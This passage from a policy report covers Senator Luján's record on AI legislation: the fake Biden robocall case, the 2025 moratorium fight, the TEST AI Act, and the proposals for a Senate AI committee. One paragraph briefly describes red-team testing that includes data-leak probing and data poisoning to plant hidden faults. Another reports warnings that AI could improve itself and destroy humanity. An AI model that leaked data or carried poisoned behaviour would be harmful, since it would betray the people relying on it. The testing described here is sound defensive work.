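Near the end, Luján asked whether existing law covered AI-generated scam calls. The main law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center said it covered these calls. Megan Brown, who represented an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, thought it covered some voice cloning. Rudolph said that people who clone voices to commit crimes would ignore the law, and Saunders agreed that it was not effective against scams. Luján said he was "concerned that it does not" cover the calls, because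 the technology had barely existed when Congress wrote it.

The witnesses' account of what the law covered was more accurate, as the FCC confirmed within four months. In his opening statement, Luján had raised a more persistent problem, that the FCC's fines often went uncollected. The FCC can impose a fine but depends on the Justice Department to collect it. In a letter for the hearing, the agency's enforcement chief, Loyaan Egal, wrote that the FCC had referred eight robocall fines to the department since 2018 and that the department was pursuing two of them.

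The hearing was mostly about fraud against families. Klobuchar briefly raised the danger of calls that imitated a politician.

### The fake Biden call

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The call dismissed the primary with one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey," and told voters to "save your vote for the November election." It said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

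Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and hired an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, to make the recording for $150. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) counted 9,581 calls. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden because he was not on the ballot. Kramer told investigators that people were more likely to answer a local number.

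On February 8 the FCC ruled that the 1991 law's words "artificial or prerecorded voice" include AI-generated voices. The law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that AI robocalls remained legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, which generally require the recipient's consent, with some exemptions. Many headlines, however, described AI robocalls as now illegal.

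In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. The fine did not depend on the ruling, and the agency would have needed a different case against him if he had used his own number. As Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out, the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, of breaking the 1991 law. Lingo settled with the agency for $1 million.

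New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. He testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

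The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued Kramer. He never appeared, so the court treated their factual claims as true. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 law and two state laws. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and required less proof. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but the Voting Rights Act also forbids attempted intimidation.

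In November the judge ordered Kramer to pay the voters $22,500 in total and barred him from repeating the scheme. The League of Women Voters overstated the ruling when it said it set "a critical precedent", because nobody argued Kramer's side and the magistrate judge had assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act. Kramer told reporters he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC (Insurance Journal (2025)). His refusal to pay the FCC's $6 million fine was the problem Luján had described in 2023, and a better definition of AI voices would not solve it.

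### The 2025 moratorium

By 2025 more than two dozen states had laws on election deepfakes, while Congress had passed none of Klobuchar's three bills. That May, House Republicans added a moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems. It would have preempted, or overridden, those state laws, but the bill contained no federal AI rules to replace them.

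Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Its rules exclude provisions unrelated to spending or revenue. Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to BEAD, the federal broadband fund. A state that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy.

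Senators also disagreed about how much money was at stake. In late June Cruz released a revised text that he said would restrict only states that took money from a new $500 million fund, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. Maria Cantwell replied that it still held all $42 billion of BEAD "hostage" (Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025)). The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the moratorium, thought a later update had fixed nearly every problem with the original BEAD money, but that one ambiguous phrase could still put it at risk. The share for Luján's state, New Mexico, was about $675 million.

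New Mexico also had a law to lose. In 2024 it began requiring disclaimers on campaign ads that contain deceptive AI-made media, and made it a crime to distribute such media knowingly in order to mislead voters. The law has exceptions for satire and for news organisations. The moratorium's effect on it would have depended on the version:

- The House text spared provisions that carried criminal penalties, so the criminal ban would probably have survived. The disclaimer rule was more exposed where the state enforced it through civil penalties. New Mexico could have argued that the rule regulated campaigns, not AI systems, but it applied specifically to AI-made material, which would have weakened that argument.
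- Cruz's version would have given the state a choice between enforcing any part of the law that the moratorium covered and accepting the federal money.
- A compromise between Cruz and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and people's likenesses, as Neenan (2025) reported. A deepfake law might have qualified as a likeness law, but the exemption excluded laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

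Supporters of the moratorium argued that developers could not reasonably follow 50 sets of rules, and that small companies would suffer most because they could least afford lawyers. Election ads are a fairly good example, since a presidential campaign that posts one video online may face different definitions of a deepfake and different label wording in each state. Congress could solve this by requiring a single national label. The moratorium would instead have removed many of the state rules and left the campaign with no label requirement.

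That absence drove much of the opposition. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) warned that the measure could damage public trust at a time of rapid technological change. Inside Privacy reported that state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell and the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

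Luján and 98 other senators voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment. A public explanation of Luján's reasons is hard to find. Even Cruz voted for removal, so the vote is little evidence of how Luján differs from other senators. Cantwell said states should remain free to "fight robocalls, deepfakes" and pass laws on autonomous vehicles (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Luján had worked on two of those subjects.

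### The executive order and the 2026 proposals

Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order with the same goal. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose their share of the BEAD money left over after the program had paid for building networks.

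An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so New Mexico can keep enforcing its campaign-media law unless a court or Congress stops it. But the threat to the state's funding may influence what its legislators pass next. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law, and in March 2026 the White House published its recommendations. It urged Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens, while leaving states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect children. Congress's wording of that exception would determine whether a law on election deepfakes counts as fraud prevention or as AI regulation.

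Luján does not appear to have set out a detailed public position on the order or the recommendations. In 2025 he voted against a moratorium that offered no federal protections in exchange, so that vote does not show whether he would accept preemption as part of a strong national law. The AI CONSENT Act is a better clue because it would have left stronger state laws in place.

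## AI testing, public research and oversight of AI companies

### The TEST AI Act

Any national AI law would need officials who could test AI systems. Luján has twice introduced the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act to build that capacity. He introduced the first version, S. 3162, on October 30, 2023, with Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin and Republicans John Thune, Jim Risch and Marsha Blackburn, according to Akin's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan TEST AI Act*.

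The bill would have split the work between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy. NIST develops measurement standards, including for AI. The department's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience with classified work. The two agencies would have signed an agreement to set up testbeds, controlled facilities with the computers, data and methods needed to test AI systems.

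If the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted an AI system to summarise patients' records for doctors, NIST would decide what to measure, such as how often a summary leaves out a drug allergy. A laboratory would run the system on thousands of records whose contents the testers already knew, and count the omissions for different groups of patients. Testers would also attack the system. They might try to make it reveal another patient's details, or add false records to its training data, known as data poisoning, to see whether it learned a hidden fault. The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), from Senator Luján's office, lists biased data, poisoning and leaks among the risks. The department could then compare the system's error rate with a rival product's, but it would still have to decide what rate was acceptable.

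The 2023 version expressly allowed classified testbeds "as necessary". Some tests need secrecy because they rely on classified knowledge. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, testers have to know which of its answers are correct.

Luján introduced the second version, S. 1633, on May 7, 2025, with Blackburn, Durbin, Risch and Peter Welch. His office no longer listed classified testbeds among the main features. *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), from Senator Luján's office, describes a pilot program that would write into law the work NIST and the Energy Department were already doing together. That would make it harder for a later administration to drop. The pilot concentrates on AI systems that federal agencies use, and has three other parts:

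- A working group from government, universities and industry would advise on how to measure performance, reliability, security, privacy and bias.
- The testing strategy would be public, so that developers and researchers could use it too.
- NIST would have two years to build testbeds and demonstrate standards, and would report to Congress after the first demonstration, according to PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025).

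Publishing the strategy can let developers tune their systems to pass the tests. Testers can limit this by publishing their methods but keeping the actual questions private. The working group's list also omits language, which came first in Luján's 2023 letter on AI audits. Tests of performance or bias could cover language only if the group chose to include it.

Neither version would require private developers to submit their models for testing. The first was meant to improve both commercial and federal systems, but its instructions were for NIST and the Energy Department. In endorsing the 2025 bill, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that companies and agencies were using AI in high-stakes settings "without independent oversight or clear standards". The bill would help with standards, but independent oversight of a company that refused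 to cooperate would require a different law.

The Commerce Committee approved the first version, but the full Senate never voted on it (CDO Magazine, 2025). The second went to the same committee on the day Luján introduced it. In July 2026, PolicyRisk still listed its status as introduced. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Thune has largely controlled the Senate's schedule since he became majority leader in January 2025, but he did not help introduce the second version.

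### New Mexico's laboratories

Luján's state has two of the Energy Department's largest laboratories, the nuclear weapons labs Los Alamos and Sandia. He consulted both labs, NIST and the Energy Department for several months while developing the first bill, according to *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*, from his office. Earlier in 2023, he, Durbin, Risch and Blackburn had founded the Senate National Labs Caucus, an informal group that seeks legislation to raise the labs' profile and support their work on energy and security.

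All four founders represent states with Energy Department laboratories, and Risch praised Idaho's in his statement on the bill. Giving the laboratories a new job therefore serves the sponsors' home states, which probably helped the bill attract support from both parties. There is still a good case for using the laboratories, because they have the computers and the security clearances. OpenAI has also trusted them with a copy of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2025 that the company had given no other organisation a copy.

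### The 2023 accountability bill

In November 2023, John Thune introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312, which included duties for companies. Luján was an original cosponsor, although his office put his name first in its announcement, as it later did with the AI CONSENT Act.

The bill set different duties for two classes of system. "High-impact" systems were broadly those that affect people's access to things like housing, jobs and credit. Organisations using them would have had to send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. "Critical-impact" systems included those that run critical infrastructure, and organisations using them would have had to carry out detailed risk assessments and certify that they met federal standards.

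Consider a company that uses AI to run part of the power grid. *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), from Senator Luján's office, sets out what would have happened:

1. The Commerce Department would have sent Congress and an advisory committee of industry representatives a five-year plan for testing and certification. The plan had to include a way of judging whether standards were necessary at all.
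2. The department could then have set testing standards, after taking public comments.
3. The company would have tested its own system and certified that it complied, unless the department had granted it an exemption.
4. If the company later found that the system fell short, it would have had to tell the department immediately and propose a repair. The department could have ordered it to do more.

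The third step, self-certification, is the weak one because a company under pressure to launch would have judged its own work. Luján had asked for audits in his letter to the NTIA. But Roger Wicker, a Republican cosponsor, wanted a "light-touch framework" that would not stifle a promising technology, and self-certification was one of the concessions made for Republican support. It also meant the Commerce Department would not have to inspect systems it had little ability to test. The TEST AI Act would have improved that ability, since its testbeds could have supplied the measurements the standards depended on.

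The bill would also have required large internet platforms to tell users when they showed them material made with generative AI. NIST would have researched ways to record where online content came from, so the bill also covered the labelling Luján wanted for political ads.

Luján also joined Maria Cantwell and the Indiana Republican Todd Young on the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The act would have given a legal basis to NIST's AI Safety Institute, which worked with companies to test their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

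The Commerce Committee passed both this bill and Thune's in 2024, but neither went further. At a hearing in May 2025, Cantwell said they were among seven bills the committee had passed that "kind of got stuck" after the election. She thought Ted Cruz had not been ready to negotiate over them, according to the transcript that Lima-Strong (2025) published in *Transcript*.

### Computing power for researchers

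University researchers, like government laboratories, can act as a check on AI companies by studying their models' failures, but few universities can afford the computers that the largest models require. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan to give researchers shared, public computing power, data and tools. The National Security Commission on AI recommended it, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence developed the idea, and a federal task force published a plan for building it in 2023. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024.

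The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law. Young introduced the current version, S. 4441, on April 29, 2026. The Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in the last Congress, according to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, an announcement from the office of Martin Heinrich, New Mexico's other senator. Heinrich has worked on the idea since before the task force existed.

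A week after the bill's introduction, The Lobby News' *A bill to establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2026) listed Heinrich, Chuck Schumer, Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Jon Husted as cosponsors, but not Luján. Neither his absence from this early list nor Heinrich's leadership of the bill is evidence of Luján's position on it.

Luján has supported a narrower research bill, the AI Innovation and Efficiency (AIDE) Act, which would increase support for research into environmental uses of AI. In his office's announcement, *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Support Research of Emerging AI-Enabled Green Technologies*, he called himself a proud cosponsor and gave New Mexico's work on smart electricity grids as an example.

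### Questions to AI executives, May 2025

On May 8, 2025, the day after he reintroduced the TEST AI Act, Luján questioned four executives at a Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had said that requiring developers to vet their systems with the government before release would be "disastrous". When a senator asked about a milder option, having NIST set standards, Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

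Luján thanked Altman and Smith for their companies' work with the AI Safety Institute, and Altman and Su for their partnerships with the national laboratories. He then asked Altman and Su how those partnerships helped science, acknowledging that Senator Tammy Duckworth had already asked this. Altman said that scientists used OpenAI's latest models to review literature, propose experiments and analyse data. He said scientists at the laboratories had found earlier models "kind of cool" but called the new ones a "legitimate game changer". Su said the laboratories could combine traditional supercomputing with AI. Both were describing their own companies' products, and chips from Su's company, AMD, power the Energy Department's two fastest supercomputers.

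Luján next asked Altman and Su why federal investment in basic research and standards bodies was crucial to their companies. Altman said the industry should work out the standards before anyone adopted them officially, because "a bad standard can really set things back". On research, Su said the laboratories could pursue speculative work that companies would not.

Altman's half of the answer mattered more for Luján's bill, which would have NIST lead the work on standards, with industry as one of several advisers. Altman had a point about timing, since a test designed for one generation of models may measure little that matters in the next. But developers who write the standards for their own products have a reason to choose ones they already meet. Smith had given Young a better argument for acting early. He said the United States never passed a national privacy law, so most large American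 companies now follow Europe's at home because that is more efficient. Cruz was hostile to standards, calling them a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Luján did not follow up on Altman's answer. He described the TEST AI Act as a bill that would "simply improve" the government's ability to test AI, then accused President Trump of "annihilating budgets for basic research". He asked his colleagues to protect the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's Office of Science.

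Luján's most specific questions were about data centres, which he said strained energy and water supplies without necessarily bringing many long-term jobs. He asked Smith how many engineers Microsoft had working on reducing energy use, and what it did to save water. Smith did not know the number and offered to find it, much as Zuckerberg had in 2018. Smith said Microsoft's newer cooling systems recycled almost all the water they used. He added that the company aimed to return more water to communities than it consumed, and had more than 90 projects for this, including one on New Mexico's San Juan River. Intrator could not give a number of engineers either, but said liquid cooling had made CoreWeave's centres much more efficient.

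Finally, Luján asked all four to answer yes or no on whether people across the country needed fast, affordable internet for AI to reach its potential. Su said yes. Luján told the chair he would submit his other questions in writing.

Luján spent most of his turn on research partnerships, budget cuts and data centres. He mentioned testing only briefly and did not ask the companies whether they would accept mandatory tests. By July 2026 the issue had come up in his own subcommittee, where a witness at the "Intelligent Networks" hearing called for the government to test models before release.

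### The proposed select committee on AI

On September 28, 2026, Luján urged Majority Leader Thune and Democratic leader Schumer to create a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. The Senate sets up select committees for particular subjects, usually to investigate them. Luján argued that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

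Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written to the same two leaders with the same request earlier that month. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just resigned and warned that the industry was rushing to build systems that could improve themselves and destroy humanity. Another of the company's scientists had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Gallego argued that Congress did not have to settle "every disagreement among experts about timelines or probabilities" before it acted.

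The committee proposed in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Gallego's office, would start work with the new Congress in January 2027. Both parties would share its leadership and seats. It would have the power to subpoena testimony and documents, and would hold hearings on subjects from national security and jobs to children's safety, elections and energy. It would also recommend legislation.

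Existing committees were already working on several of these subjects. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were drafting an AI safety bill in early September, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said no other bill stood a chance before 2027. In October, Cantwell published principles for regulating AI that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cruz and Cantwell lead the committee that would handle much of this legislation, and a new panel could compete with it for witnesses, staff and attention. The panel could also delay a bill if senators waited for its recommendations.

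Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. They take control on January 3, 2027, and with it gain the power to issue subpoenas, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. After the elections, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader, and AI became an issue in the contest.

On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates asking for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. He suggested outside evaluation of AI companies, a possible ban on systems that improve themselves, and a select committee. In response to concern about competing panels, he wrote that the committee "could complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied by proposing instead a bipartisan joint House-Senate committee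 and more support for the existing committees' oversight. His plan also included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). House Democrats were reportedly preparing their own select committee (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

The strongest argument for Luján's proposal is that AI issues fall under several committees. The Commerce Committee can deal with NIST and consumer protection, but other committees handle the armed forces, the courts and employment, and a single body could follow a problem across all of these areas. The need for subpoenas is a weaker argument, because Democratic chairs will be able to seek them from January without a new committee.

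A select committee would also do little about what stopped the TEST AI Act and the 2023 accountability bill. Both cleared a committee with bipartisan support but failed because the full Senate never voted on them. Ending debate takes 60 votes on most bills, and also on a resolution to create a committee if opponents block it. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Luján and Gallego gave Republicans a reason to join by asking for a bipartisan panel, but Republicans could also object that Hickenlooper told his party's leaders the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust".
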